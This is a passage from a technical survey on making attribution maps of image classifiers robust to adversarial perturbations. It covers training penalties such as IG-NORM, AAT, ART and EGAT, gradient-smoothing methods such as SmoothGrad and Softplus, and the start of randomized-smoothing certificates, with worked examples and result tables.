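For small perturbation budgets, maximizing the sum of the feature contributions is nearly equivalent to maximizing the sum of their absolute values. Let g be the gradient of the loss at x and δ the perturbation, with every |δᵢ| at most ε. Feature i then contributes about gᵢδᵢ, and the largest possible sum is ε‖g‖₁, which the attacker reaches by setting δᵢ = ε·sign(gᵢ). No contribution is negative under this perturbation, so none cancel, and the largest sum of absolute values is also ε‖g‖₁. The two objectives differ only to the extent that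 the gradient changes within the budget, which is a reason to expect ordinary adversarial training to deliver much of the benefit.

In a one-layer model the agreement is exact. Suppose the loss is φ(−y w·x), where y is a label of +1 or −1, w is the list of weights, and φ is differentiable, convex and never decreasing. Logistic regression has this form. Chen and colleagues prove that with λ = 1 and an L∞ budget, the plain sum and the absolute sum give the same objective:

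Σ φ(−y w·x + ε‖w‖₁)

For example, with w = (2, −1) and ε = 0.1, the worst perturbation adds 0.3 to the argument of φ. Two thirds of the resulting rise in loss goes to the first feature and one third to the second, and both attributions are positive.

They conclude that for one-layer models robust interpretation coincides with robust prediction. The theorem covers the mildest case of the problem, because the gradient map of a one-layer score w·x is w at every input and an attacker cannot change it.

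### The penalty and the map a user sees

The penalty uses integrated gradients from x to x̃, which can behave very differently from the map a user looks at, computed from a fixed baseline such as a black image.

Suppose max(x₁, x₂) stands in for the loss and the input moves in a straight line from (0.50, 0.49) to (0.49, 0.50). Only x₁ affects the loss in the first half of the move, contributing −0.005, and only x₂ affects it in the second half, contributing +0.005. These contributions sum to 0, and their absolute values sum to 0.01. But the IG map from a zero baseline changes from (0.50, 0) to (0, 0.50), a total absolute change of 1.00, which is 100 times the penalised 0.01.

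For x₁ + x₂, the same move gives a penalty of 0.02, twice as much, even though the gradient map never changes and the IG map changes by only 0.02. The penalty can therefore be higher for the more stable function.

If the path from the baseline to x̃ passed through x, the old map plus IG(x, x̃) would equal the new map, and the two quantities would match. Standard IG follows a straight line from the baseline to each input, so they generally differ. A small penalty limits how strongly the loss changes with each feature, but it does not guarantee a stable map, so the method has to be justified by its results.

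### Results on four datasets

Chen and colleagues ran tests on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, GTSRB (German traffic signs) and Flower (17 flower classes). They attacked IG maps with the top-k attack of Ghorbani and colleagues, using the same budgets as in training: 0.3 for MNIST, 0.1 for Fashion-MNIST, and 8/255 for the other two. They set k to 1,000 for Flower and 100 elsewhere, and counted only images that the network classified correctly. Adversarial accuracy is accuracy under a separate attack on the predictions.

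| Dataset | Training | Natural accuracy | Adversarial accuracy | Top-k overlap | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Natural | 99.2% | 0.0% | 46.6% | 0.18 |
| | Adversarial | 98.4% | 92.5% | 62.6% | 0.24 |
| | IG-NORM | 98.7% | 81.4% | 71.4% | 0.28 |
| | IG-SUM-NORM | 98.3% | 88.2% | 72.5% | 0.31 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Natural | 90.9% | 0.0% | 39.0% | 0.46 |
| | Adversarial | 85.7% | 73.0% | 46.1% | 0.63 |
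| | IG-NORM | 85.1% | 66.0% | 59.2% | 0.62 |
| | IG-SUM-NORM | 85.4% | 70.3% | 72.1% | 0.67 |
| GTSRB | Natural | 98.6% | 21.1% | 54.2% | 0.68 |
| | Adversarial | 97.6% | 83.2% | 68.9% | 0.75 |
| | IG-NORM | 97.0% | 75.2% | 74.8% | 0.76 |
| | IG-SUM-NORM | 95.7% | 77.1% | 74.0% | 0.77 |
| Flower | Natural | 86.8% | 0.0% | 8.1% | 0.50 |
| | Adversarial | 83.8% | 41.9% | 55.9% | 0.78 |
| | IG-NORM | 85.3% | 24.3% | 64.7% | 0.76 |
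| | IG-SUM-NORM | 82.4% | 47.1% | 66.3% | 0.80 |

IG-SUM-NORM beats ordinary adversarial training on both attribution measures on every dataset. But adversarial training, which doesn't use attributions, achieves much of the same improvement over natural training. The next table gives the gain from adversarial training as a share of the gain from IG-SUM-NORM. The last column comes from a repeat of the experiment with gradient maps instead of IG maps.

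| Dataset | Top-k overlap, IG | Kendall's τ, IG | Top-k overlap, gradient maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 62% | 49% | 70% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 21% | 77% | 110% |
| GTSRB | 74% | 82% | 80% |
| Flower | 82% | 94% | 80% |

On the two datasets of colour photographs, adversarial training gives between 74% and 94% of the gain. On Fashion-MNIST, it gives only a fifth of the gain in top-k overlap for IG maps, but it does better than IG-SUM-NORM for gradient maps (58% overlap against 55%). The team had no explanation for the difference and called for more investigation.

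The striking Flower results come from only 136 test images. The natural network classified 118 of them correctly, the adversarially trained network 114, and the IG-SUM-NORM network 112. That two-image difference is too small to show that IG-SUM-NORM reduces accuracy more than adversarial training does. GTSRB is better evidence because it has 12,630 test images. Its natural accuracy fell from 98.6% to 97.6% with adversarial training and to 95.7% with IG-SUM-NORM.

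### A poorly optimised penalty

Chen and colleagues also report that training did not minimise the attribution penalty well. When IG-NORM training on MNIST stopped, the ordinary loss was around 1 but the penalty was still between 10 and 20. They suggest that second derivatives may be numerically unstable in deep networks, or that the architecture may be unsuited to robust attributions. Gradient descent became very unstable as they made networks deeper.

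Another of their experiments suggests the same thing. They varied the number of points used to approximate the integral in the weight step, from 10 to 100, with IG-NORM on MNIST. Top-100 overlap fell from 71.4% with 50 points to 63.6% with 60 and 59.7% with 100, although more points approximate the integral more accurately, so the results should have levelled off. With 100 points, IG-NORM did worse than ordinary adversarial training on both overlap (59.7% against 62.6%) and Kendall's τ (0.22 against 0.24).

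The main table uses 50 points because that setting gave the most robust attributions. On MNIST, IG-NORM's advantage over adversarial training is smaller than the variation caused by this setting, which should hardly matter. IG-SUM-NORM's advantage on several datasets is harder to dismiss, though the team likewise tried three penalty weights and kept the most robust.

### Comparing the maps themselves

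Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues (2020), in *FAR*, wrote down a more general objective, a framework for attributional robustness:

minimise Σ [ ℓ(x) + λ × max d(S(x̃), S(x)) ]

S can be any smooth attribution method, and d can be any smooth measure of dissimilarity. If S is IG with x as the baseline and d is the summed absolute difference, the framework reduces to IG-NORM, because IG from x to itself is zero. The framework also allows an external target map in place of S(x).

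Their own method, adversarial attributional training (AAT), uses IG from a black baseline and penalises

d = (1 − Pearson correlation) / 2

It therefore compares the maps a user would see. In the max example the two IG maps have a correlation of −1, so the penalty is 1, its maximum. A second version, AdvAAT, also computes the classification loss on the perturbed image to train for robust predictions as well.

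Ivankay and colleagues tested on five datasets, using a seven-step attack on the top-scored pixels. The table shows three of the datasets, including Restricted ImageNet, a version of ImageNet with fewer, broader classes.

| Dataset | Training | Natural accuracy | Adversarial accuracy | Top-k overlap | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Natural | 99.4% | 12.1% | 43% | 0.10 |
| | Adversarial | 98.9% | 92.7% | 52% | 0.19 |
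| | AAT | 98.4% | 0.0% | 76% | 0.72 |
| | AdvAAT | 98.7% | 77.1% | 77% | 0.73 |
| CIFAR-10 | Natural | 89.9% | 0.0% | 17% | −0.02 |
| | Adversarial | 80.3% | 43.9% | 66% | 0.66 |
| | AAT | 73.7% | 0.4% | 86% | 0.70 |
| | AdvAAT | 72.2% | 24.9% | 90% | 0.71 |
| Restricted ImageNet | Natural | 89.1% | 0.0% | 8% | 0.20 |
| | Adversarial | 80.0% | 68.2% | 81% | 0.78 |
| | AAT | 88.4% | 0.0% | 91% | 0.78 |
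| | AdvAAT | 80.2% | 61.1% | 90% | 0.79 |

The AAT rows are the most informative because they show that training for stable maps does little to protect predictions, even though adversarial training makes maps more stable. On all three datasets, AAT made the maps much more stable but left the predictions fully vulnerable to attack.

This seems to conflict with an inequality in *Attributional Robustness Training using Input-Gradient Spatial Alignment*. If S gives IG maps from a fixed baseline, completeness implies that

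|f(x̃) − f(x)| ≤ ‖S(x̃) − S(x)‖₁

so a map that barely moves means a class score that barely moves. The answer is that Pearson correlation ignores scale. If every IG score falls to a tenth of its value, the correlation is still 1, but the class score has lost nine tenths of its rise above the baseline.

On Restricted ImageNet, AAT kept natural accuracy within one percentage point of the naturally trained network's, while adversarial training lowered it by nine points. AAT might therefore suit an application that needs stable attribution maps but does not face attacks on its predictions. On CIFAR-10, however, AAT lost 16 points and adversarial training about 10.

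The team also found that the benefit of adversarial training depends on the network's starting weights. They trained MNIST networks using seven common initialization schemes. After adversarial training, accuracy hardly varied, but top-k overlap for gradient maps ranged from 11% to 40%, and Kendall's τ from 0.01 to 0.55. With AAT, the ranges were 30% to 39% and 0.18 to 0.28. A comparison of the two methods based on a single adversarially trained network could therefore favor either one.

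### Aligning the gradient with the image

The spatial-alignment paper takes a different route. Its method, called ART, does not compare two maps at all. The argument starts from the triangle inequality, with g(x) for the gradient map:

‖g(x + δ) − g(x)‖ ≤ ‖g(x + δ) − (x + δ)‖ + ‖g(x) − x‖ + ‖δ‖

The right-hand side is small if the gradient map is close to the image everywhere in the neighbourhood. A map identical to the image can change only as much as the image does.

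ART adds a loss term that falls as the image gets closer, in cosine distance, to the gradient of the correct class and farther from the gradient of the strongest wrong class. For each training image, ART searches for the perturbation that maximizes this term, then trains both classification and alignment on the perturbed image.

The bound is valid but can be very loose. For a linear model w·x, the left-hand side is zero at every input, but the right-hand side is large unless w resembles x. ART therefore penalises many stable maps because they do not resemble the input image. Ivankay and colleagues object that black pixels have the value 0 and so contribute nothing to the alignment, whatever their gradient. On MNIST, where most pixels are black, they measured a top-k overlap of 52% for ART, the same as for adversarial training.

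The ART paper reports better results for its method on colour images. The results are for IG maps under the attack of Ghorbani and colleagues, with a perturbation budget of 8/255. SVHN is a dataset of house numbers.

| Dataset | Top-k overlap: natural | Adversarial | ART | Natural accuracy: natural | Adversarial | ART |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 40% | 69% | 93% | 95.3% | 87.3% | 89.8% |
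| SVHN | 60% | 40% | 61% | 95.7% | 92.8% | 95.5% |
| GTSRB | 69% | 86% | 92% | 99.4% | 98.4% | 98.5% |
| Flower | 38% | 81% | 80% | 93.9% | 92.6% | 93.2% |

ART was more accurate than adversarial training on all four datasets, and its maps were much more stable on CIFAR-10. Under a targeted attack on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, top-k overlap was also higher for ART (71%) than for adversarial training (32%). On Flower, however, adversarial training had slightly higher overlap than ART. On SVHN, adversarial training had lower overlap than natural training, so it does not always stabilise maps. ART raised overlap on SVHN by one point, although it raised Kendall's τ from 0.57 to 0.73.

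The paper also reprints the 2019 figures for IG-NORM and IG-SUM-NORM and claims a large improvement on them, but those figures come from a much smaller network than the paper's own. Even with natural training alone, the larger network had a top-k overlap of 38% on Flower, 30 points higher than the smaller network's 8%.

### Treating pixels differently

IG-NORM weights a given change in attribution equally at every pixel and uses only the loss for the correct label. *Enhanced Regularizers for Attributional Robustness* (Sarkar, Sarkar and Balasubramanian, 2020) replaces it with two penalties that change both properties.

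The first penalty pushes the map for the correct class to concentrate on a few pixels and the map for the strongest wrong class to be nearly uniform. The rationale is that objects are compact and usually fill only part of a picture. A concentrated map should also be harder to reorder, because its top scores are well above the rest. But the penalty applies even when the class depends on many pixels, as it may for textures or scenes.

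The second penalty weights changes by importance. Let aᵢ be a pixel's IG score from a black baseline, and cᵢ its IG score from x to x̃. Then

penalty = Σ |cᵢ| (where cᵢ opposes aᵢ) + Σ |aᵢcᵢ| (where cᵢ reinforces aᵢ)

The penalty counts any decrease in a pixel's attribution in full, but weights an increase by the score the pixel already had. An attacker could exploit this by promoting unimportant pixels. A rise of 0.50 in a pixel that scored 0.01 adds only 0.005 to the penalty, but could easily bring that pixel into the top k. The penalty also assumes that cᵢ equals the difference between two maps from the black baseline, but in the max example they differ by a factor of 100.

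Sarkar and colleagues used the same four datasets and small networks as the 2019 work. Their method raised top-k overlap from IG-SUM-NORM's 72.5% to 81.0% on MNIST, from 72.1% to 81.5% on Fashion-MNIST, from 74.0% to 77.2% on GTSRB and from 66.3% to 69.5% on Flower. Natural accuracy was equal or slightly higher. Either penalty alone also beat IG-SUM-NORM on the three datasets where the team tested the penalties separately. However, they describe their figures as medians, while the 2019 paper describes the same IG-SUM-NORM figures as averages, so the smaller gains are uncertain.

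With the larger network from the ART paper, their overlap on Flower was 95.5%, about 15 points above both ART and adversarial training, but natural accuracy was two to three points lower. On GTSRB, their overlap was nearly the same as ART's, at 92.1% versus 92.0%.

### From distance to ranking

Distance-based penalties ignore the order of features. They are the same for altered maps A and B from the first section, although only B keeps the original order. Wang and Kong therefore propose cosine similarity as the regulariser. Its penalty (1 minus the similarity) is 0.29 for map A and 0.13 for map B. AAT's Pearson penalty differs more between the maps, at 0.52 for A and 0.06 for B.

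Their theorem linking cosine similarity to Kendall's τ concerns only the expected τ, so the order can still change in a particular case. In the max example, features swap ranks between the two Shapley maps, but the maps have a cosine similarity of 0.999, so training on cosine similarity gives almost no incentive to prevent the swap.

Ranking-gap training, the idea behind R2ET, directly targets the order of the features. If no score can change by more than c, two features keep their order whenever their scores are more than 2c apart. The same features therefore remain in the top k if the gap between the k-th score and the next one exceeds 2c. Training can widen that gap or make it close more slowly as the input changes.

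For gradient maps, the rate depends on the input Hessian. The difference ∂f/∂xᵢ − ∂f/∂xⱼ changes at a rate of at most ‖Hᵢ − Hⱼ‖, where Hᵢ and Hⱼ are rows of the Hessian. If r is the largest value of this norm nearby, the order survives any perturbation with

‖δ‖ < (∂f/∂xᵢ − ∂f/∂xⱼ) / r

In the smoothed max example with β = 10, the gap at (0.50, 0.49) is 0.050 and r is 7.07. Dividing the gap by r gives 0.0071, which is the true distance to the crease, where the two features swap rank.

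The condition also shows why a low overall Hessian norm is neither necessary nor sufficient for a stable ranking. Curvature that raises both scores together doesn't change their order, while even a tiny amount of curvature can reverse two scores that are nearly equal. For inputs where the model uses two features equally, the correct explanation gives them equal scores, and a training method that separates those scores has to change the model.

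### Stable maps of the right features

All of these methods could succeed with a network that relies on the wrong evidence. If a classifier recognises cows by the grass behind them, an attribution map that consistently highlights the grass is still robust. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) raise this objection to earlier attribution training in *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models*, and try to address it by also guiding which parts of the image the map highlights.

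Their method, EGAT, uses Grad-CAM, which builds a coarse heatmap from a convolutional layer's activations and the gradients of the class score. To the ordinary loss EGAT adds three terms:

- a stability term, which compares the network's predictions and its heatmaps on the original and the perturbed image;
- a guidance term, which compares the heatmap with a guide map of where the network should look;
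- a mixing term, which asks for correct predictions and consistent heatmaps on blends of two images from the same class, and for small heatmap scores overall.

EGAT searches for the perturbed image by maximising only the classification loss. It therefore trains heatmaps to withstand attacks on predictions rather than the attacks that would change the heatmaps most.

Human annotators could draw the guide maps, but this is expensive, so the team used a greyscale copy of each image. The guide therefore marks whatever is bright, which is sensible for a white dog on a dark floor but misleading for a black dog on snow. Sarkar and colleagues had raised the same objection to ART, which fails when the object is darker than its surroundings.

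The experiments used a 50-layer network and eight photo datasets, four of everyday objects and four from wildlife cameras. EGAT had far higher adversarial accuracy than the competing methods. On Caltech101, one of the object datasets, it reached 98%, compared with 77% for the best competitor. But the competitors did not include ordinary adversarial training. Without the guidance term, EGAT still reached 97% on Caltech101 and matched or beat the full method on six of the other seven datasets, so the robustness does not come from the guidance term.

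The effect of guidance on the heatmaps is less clear. The team measured comprehensiveness, the fall in the predicted probability when they removed the highest-scored regions (higher is better), and sufficiency, the fall when they kept only those regions (lower is better). Adding the guidance term improved comprehensiveness on four of the eight collections and worsened it on four. It improved sufficiency on two and worsened it on six. The experiments include no attribution attack and report neither top-k overlap nor rank correlation, so they cannot show how stable EGAT's maps are compared with those of earlier methods.

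They do include a recent test of IG-NORM, one of the competing methods. Its adversarial accuracy was lower than that of natural training on six of the eight datasets. Adversarial accuracy measures the robustness of predictions, not of attribution maps, and IG-NORM may have been poorly tuned. Still, the result is consistent with the 2019 finding that the penalty becomes hard to optimise in deeper networks.

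Better guides seem to help. When the team replaced the greyscale copies with human-labelled guides, accuracy on photographs from a dataset not used in training rose from 47% to 57% in one test and from 39% to 45% in another.

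## Averaging gradients over noisy inputs

Retraining a large network takes a lot of compute, and a team using someone else's model may be unable to retrain it. Smoothing at explanation time changes the attribution map but not the network's predictions, so natural accuracy cannot fall.

### SmoothGrad

In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) wanted to clean up heatmaps speckled with seemingly random pixels, not to stop attacks. In one test, they moved along a short line in pixel space from an image to a copy that a person could not tell apart from it. The network classified every image on the line correctly, but the derivatives for a single pixel fluctuated sharply. They argued that the average gradient over a neighbourhood is more meaningful than the gradient at any one point in it.

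SmoothGrad estimates this average in three steps:

1. Draw a noise vector z whose entries are independent Gaussian values with mean 0 and standard deviation σ.
2. Compute the gradient map at x + z.
3. Repeat n times with fresh noise, and average the n maps.

In symbols,

SG(x) = (1/n) × Σ ∇f(x + zₖ)

with k running from 1 to n. Any other gradient-based map, such as IG, can take the place of ∇f.

For an ImageNet classifier, Smilkov and colleagues recommend a σ of 10% to 20% of the image's pixel range, and they saw little change beyond 50 samples. They judged these results by eye because the correct map is unknown. Across 200 random images, SmoothGrad's maps looked consistently more coherent to them than gradient or IG maps, but that is not evidence about robustness.

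The noise also pushes some pixels outside the valid range, to values the network never saw in training. For a completely black pixel, this happens in half of all draws. *AdaptGrad* (2024) treats these out-of-range draws as a separate source of noise in almost every SmoothGrad map and puts their share as high as 12.6%.

### The gradient of a blurred model

SmoothGrad's expected value is the gradient map of a different function, the original model blurred with Gaussian noise:

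f_σ(x) = E[f(x + z)]

For a fixed z, the derivative of f(x + z) with respect to xᵢ is ∂f/∂xᵢ at the point x + z. Taking the average over z and swapping the order of averaging and differentiation gives

∇f_σ(x) = E[∇f(x + z)]

The right-hand side is the expected value of each map that SmoothGrad averages, and therefore of the average. Swapping the gradient and the expectation is valid for ReLU networks because their gradients have bounded length and exist everywhere except on the creases between linear pieces, where a random point lands with probability zero. Wang and colleagues prove the same identity by writing the blur as a convolution.

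A second formula shows why blurring removes creases. Write f_σ(x) as ∫ f(u) q(u − x) du, where q is the Gaussian density. Now x appears only inside q, which is smooth, so one can differentiate q instead of f:

∇f_σ(x) = E[z f(x + z)] / σ²

This formula contains no derivatives of f, so f_σ is smooth even where f has a crease.

For max(x₁, x₂), the first entry of the exact SmoothGrad map is the probability that x₁ exceeds x₂ after noise is added. With σ = 0.1, the difference between the two noise values has a standard deviation of 0.141. At (0.50, 0.49), the probability is therefore Φ(0.01/0.141) ≈ 0.53, where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The map is (0.53, 0.47) at (0.50, 0.49) and (0.47, 0.53) at (0.49, 0.50). It changes by only 0.08 between these inputs, but the two features still swap ranks.

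The result explains f_σ, while the prediction comes from f. Nothing guarantees that the two functions rank the classes in the same order.

### Uniform noise and Softplus

Wang and colleagues introduced Uniform Gradient, which replaces the Gaussian noise with noise drawn uniformly from a region of radius r around the input. They borrowed the idea from computer graphics, where programs smooth a surface by replacing each point with an aggregate of its neighbours. The averaged gradient is again the gradient of an averaged model. *Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks* (Zhou, Ma and colleagues, 2024) shows that many other noise distributions would work too. In their framework, the distribution determines the map that the average converges to, and shrinking the noise to zero recovers the original gradient map.

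Dombrowski and colleagues (2019) smooth explanations without sampling. They keep the trained ReLU network for predictions but replace ReLU with Softplus when they compute the explanation. They found that a Softplus β of around 1 works well. Their later work, described above, also uses Softplus during training.

For a network with one ReLU unit, g(x) = ReLU(w·x), they prove that this swap is equivalent to averaging over noise. The gradient of g is w where w·x is positive and zero elsewhere. Add noise of random size e along the direction of w, with density

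p(e) = β / (e^(βe/2) + e^(−βe/2))²

The noise follows a logistic distribution, a bell curve close to a Gaussian with standard deviation 1.8/β. The ReLU unit is active with probability 1/(1 + e^(−βw·x/‖w‖)), and its gradient is w when active and zero otherwise, so the average gradient is w times this probability. This equals the gradient of Softplus(w·x) with β/‖w‖ in place of β.

The table compares the methods on the max example. Uniform Gradient here draws each feature's noise from between −0.1 and 0.1. For the two sampling methods, the table gives the exact average.

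| Method | Map at (0.50, 0.49) | Map at (0.49, 0.50) | Distance between maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient map | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1.41 |
| SmoothGrad, σ = 0.1 | (0.528, 0.472) | (0.472, 0.528) | 0.080 |
| Uniform Gradient | (0.549, 0.451) | (0.451, 0.549) | 0.138 |
| Softplus, β = 10 | (0.525, 0.475) | (0.475, 0.525) | 0.071 |

The equivalence does not hold in deeper networks, because Softplus smooths each unit separately, while SmoothGrad perturbs the input and the noise passes through all the layers together. Dombrowski and colleagues report only that the two kinds of map look similar in deep networks. They also manipulated maps by attacking the ReLU network. Lowering β then restored the original explanation for all the attribution methods they considered, as did raising σ in SmoothGrad, but the attack perturbations were not designed to survive smoothing.

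Softplus smoothing needs one forward and one backward pass through the network. SmoothGrad needs one of each for every noise sample, and it typically uses 10 to 50 samples. Smoothing IG with random noise needs a gradient at every point on the path for every noise sample, so 50 samples and 20 points per path require 1,000 gradients for one map.

### How fast the averaged map can change

Differentiating the second formula for ∇f_σ once more gives the Hessian of the blurred model:

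H_σ(x) = E[(zzᵀ/σ⁴ − I/σ²) f(x + z)]

Here I is the identity matrix. Suppose |f| never exceeds F. In any single direction the average of z² is σ², so neither of the two terms can contribute more than F/σ². Hence

‖∇f_σ(x + δ) − ∇f_σ(x)‖ ≤ (2F/σ²) × ‖δ‖

This bound, from Wang and colleagues, holds for every input and perturbation and requires no knowledge of the network's weights. Class probabilities satisfy the condition with F = 1, but raw class scores usually have no fixed limit.

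The guarantee is very weak for images. An ImageNet-sized image has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values, here scaled to between 0 and 1. If f is a class probability and σ = 0.15, the constant 2F/σ² is 89. If an attacker moves every value by 8/255, the L2 length of the perturbation is 0.0314 × √150,528, or 12.2, so the bound allows the map to change by about 1,080.

A trivial bound is far tighter. The formula ∇f_σ(x) = E[z f(x + z)]/σ² implies that a SmoothGrad map is at most 0.80 × F/σ = 5.3 long, so two maps differ by at most 10.6. The 2F/σ² bound is tighter only when the perturbation is shorter than 0.12. A perturbation of that length, spread evenly over the image, changes each pixel by less than a tenth of one level.

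Noise of 15% gives little protection against changes of 3% because the noise points in random directions. A typical noise vector is much longer than the perturbation, at about 58, but its standard deviation along the attacker's chosen direction is only 0.15. The attacker moves the image 81 standard deviations in that direction, so the noisy copies of the original and altered images hardly overlap, and the two averages describe the network's behavior in different regions of input space. The averages may still agree, but that would be due to the network rather than the averaging.

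Bounding the network's slope gives a slightly stronger result. Ye and Farnia (2025) prove in *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps* that if f is L-Lipschitz, the gradient of f_σ changes at a rate of at most L/σ. For max(x₁, x₂) with σ = 0.1, this bound is 10, while the true maximum rate is 5.6. On the image, the bound is again weak, because it limits the gradient's change to less than the trivial 2L only for perturbations shorter than 0.30.

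Wang and colleagues also derive a condition, σ > √(dF/L), for SmoothGrad to be more robust than the gradient map within a distance d of the input. For the image above, L would have to exceed 540. Even then, the condition compares only upper bounds, so it doesn't establish that SmoothGrad's map is more robust. More noise also shrinks the map, so part of any fall in the absolute distance between maps comes from shorter gradients. Joo and colleagues identified the same problem in curvature penalties.

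### Finite samples

All of these bounds apply to the exact average over infinitely many noise vectors, but a program can only average finitely many. Zhou and colleagues prove that the finite average is unbiased and converges to the exact one as the number of noise vectors, n, grows.

With 50 samples, the first entry of the SmoothGrad map for max(x₁, x₂) has a standard error of 0.07. The exact entry changes by only 0.056 between the two example inputs, so sampling error alone can hide the difference. At (0.50, 0.49), nearly 30% of runs would rank x₂ above x₁. Separating the features by two standard errors would take about 1,250 samples.

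Reusing the same 50 noise vectors for every input removes the variation between runs but brings back the creases. The average is then the gradient map of

(1/50) × Σ f(x + zₖ)

and each of the 50 copies of f in this sum has its own crease. In the max example the map jumps by 0.028 at every crease, a fiftieth of the original jump. An input close enough to one of them still violates any finite λ. Certificates for the ranking of features, which also rely on random noise, have to account for the sampling error explicitly.

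### Attacks on three datasets

The bounds guarantee little, so the case for averaging depends on experiments. In 2020 Wang and colleagues attacked each attribution method directly on naturally trained networks. They used a ResNet-20 for 500 CIFAR-10 images and 500 flower photographs, and a pre-trained ResNet-50 for 1,000 ImageNet images. SmoothGrad and Uniform Gradient averaged 50 samples, and each attack ran for 50 steps.

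The table shows results for the attack on the top-scored pixels, averaged over the same four budgets as in the SSR experiments (2 to 16 pixel levels). For CIFAR-10, k was 20; for Flower, 80; and for ImageNet, 1,000. Every map in the table has the input as a factor, which IG's formula already includes when the baseline is zero.

| Dataset | Measure | Gradient map | IG | SmoothGrad | Uniform Gradient |
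|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Top-k overlap | 17% | 28% | 25% | 98% |
| | Spearman's correlation | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| | Cosine similarity | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Flower | Top-k overlap | 32% | 46% | 57% | 67% |
| | Spearman's correlation | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| | Cosine similarity | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| ImageNet | Top-k overlap | 24% | 35% | 46% | 51% |
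| | Spearman's correlation | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| | Cosine similarity | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.86 |

On ImageNet, averaging helps on every measure, and SmoothGrad's overlap is nearly twice the plain gradient map's. The figures are almost the same under the targeted attack. The benefit is less clear on the smaller images. IG has the highest rank correlation on both CIFAR-10 and Flower, and SmoothGrad's is lower than the plain gradient map's on CIFAR-10.

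Uniform Gradient's 98% overlap on CIFAR-10 seems more likely to be an error or an artefact of the calculation than a sign of near-perfect robustness. The method's other two figures are about the same as the plain gradient map's, and its noise radius was only 4 pixel levels out of 255, smaller than two of the attacker's four budgets. The overlap also stayed between 98% and 99% on networks trained in three other ways.

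Wang and colleagues suggest that image size may determine which kind of noise works better. But they also used more noise on ImageNet, raising σ from 10% to 20% of the pixel range and r from under 2% to 20%, so their results don't show whether image size or the amount of noise made the difference.

They also took perturbations optimised against the gradient map alone and applied them to the other methods, on 200 ImageNet images. This attack shifted the heatmap's centre of mass. Top-k overlap was 34% for IG, 48% for SmoothGrad and 51% for Uniform Gradient, almost the same as under the direct attacks. An attack designed for the averaged map should reduce overlap more than one that ignores the averaging. Perhaps any perturbation of this size reduces overlap by about this much, or perhaps 50 steps were too few for a strong direct attack, in which case a better adaptive attack would reduce it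 further.

Adversarial retraining made the maps more robust than averaging did. On an adversarially trained ResNet-50, the plain gradient map kept 74% of its top 1,000 pixels under the same attack. Adding SmoothGrad raised this only to 77%, while IG reached 85%.

### Stability and fidelity

More noise makes the averaged map more stable but moves it further from the original gradient map. Ye and Farnia study this trade-off, defining stability by how little the map for an image changes when the network is trained on different data. They state that this stability does not imply robustness to adversarial perturbations.

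Their stability error measures the effect of replacing a single training example, in the worst case over datasets and test inputs. They prove an upper bound on it for gradient maps and another for SmoothGrad. The SmoothGrad bound is the gradient-map bound multiplied by a factor proportional to

(1/σ)^(1/(1 + s))

where s is the product of a constant that sets the training step size and one that limits the curvature of the training loss. The paper summarises this as an improvement by a factor of 1/σ, but that is accurate only when s is close to zero. With s = 1, halving the bound takes four times as much noise.

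They define fidelity error as the L2 distance between the smoothed and the unsmoothed map of the same network, and bound it by

Λσ√m

where m is the number of features and Λ depends on the sizes of the weights. A bound of this kind requires smooth activation functions. For max(x₁, x₂), an input just beside the crease has the gradient map (1, 0) and a SmoothGrad map close to (0.5, 0.5), a distance of 0.71 however small σ is.

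They split the training set into two disjoint parts, trained a network on each, and compared the two networks' maps for the same test images. They used ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50 on ImageNet. As σ grew, the distance between the two networks' maps consistently fell and the distance from the unsmoothed maps rose. Shrinking gradients may account for some of the fall, because the distance was not normalised.

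Comparing the 500 highest-scored pixels avoids that problem. On 512 ImageNet images, with σ at 15% of the pixel range, Ye and Farnia divided the number of pixels in both networks' top-500 sets by the number in either. Smoothing raised this ratio from 0.06 to 0.12 for gradient maps and from 0.09 to 0.16 for IG. A ratio of 0.12 means the two networks shared only about a fifth of their top pixels. Smoothing also raised the ratio between networks with different architectures, from 0.03 to 0.07 for a ResNet-50 and a Swin transformer.

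A smoothed map that is less faithful to the gradient map may be more faithful to the model. In the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) from the first section, the gradient at x = 2 is zero although the feature produced the whole output. SmoothGrad with σ = 1 gives the feature a score of 0.16, because some noisy copies fall below x = 1, where the gradient is 1. This difference counts as a fidelity error, but the smoothed score is arguably the better explanation. Smilkov and colleagues left open in 2017 whether the scattered pixels in a gradient map are meaningless fluctuations or are central to the network's decision.

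Too much noise destroys information. At (0.90, 0.10), the output of max(x₁, x₂) depends only on x₁, and a small perturbation cannot change that. SmoothGrad gives (1.00, 0.00) with σ = 0.1, (0.71, 0.29) with σ = 1 and (0.52, 0.48) with σ = 10. As σ grows further, the map approaches (0.5, 0.5) at every input, which makes it almost perfectly stable but no longer shows which feature determined the output.

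## Certified bounds from random noise

The bounds on SmoothGrad limit how far the whole map can move, but on images they are too loose to show which features keep their rank. Randomized smoothing gives a tighter bound for any score that always lies between 0 and 1. This technique certifies a classifier's prediction by taking a majority vote over many noisy copies of the input. From 2019, several teams adapted it to attribution maps.

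### A bound for scores between 0 and 1

Let h(x) be a score of this kind for one feature, and let p be its average under Gaussian noise z with standard deviation σ:

p = E[h(x + z)]

If the input moves by an L2 distance of r, the new average p′ satisfies

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ) ≤ p′ ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + r/σ)

where Φ is again the normal cumulative distribution function and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. Levine, Singla and Feizi (2019), in *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning*, proved this by extending a result about classifiers.

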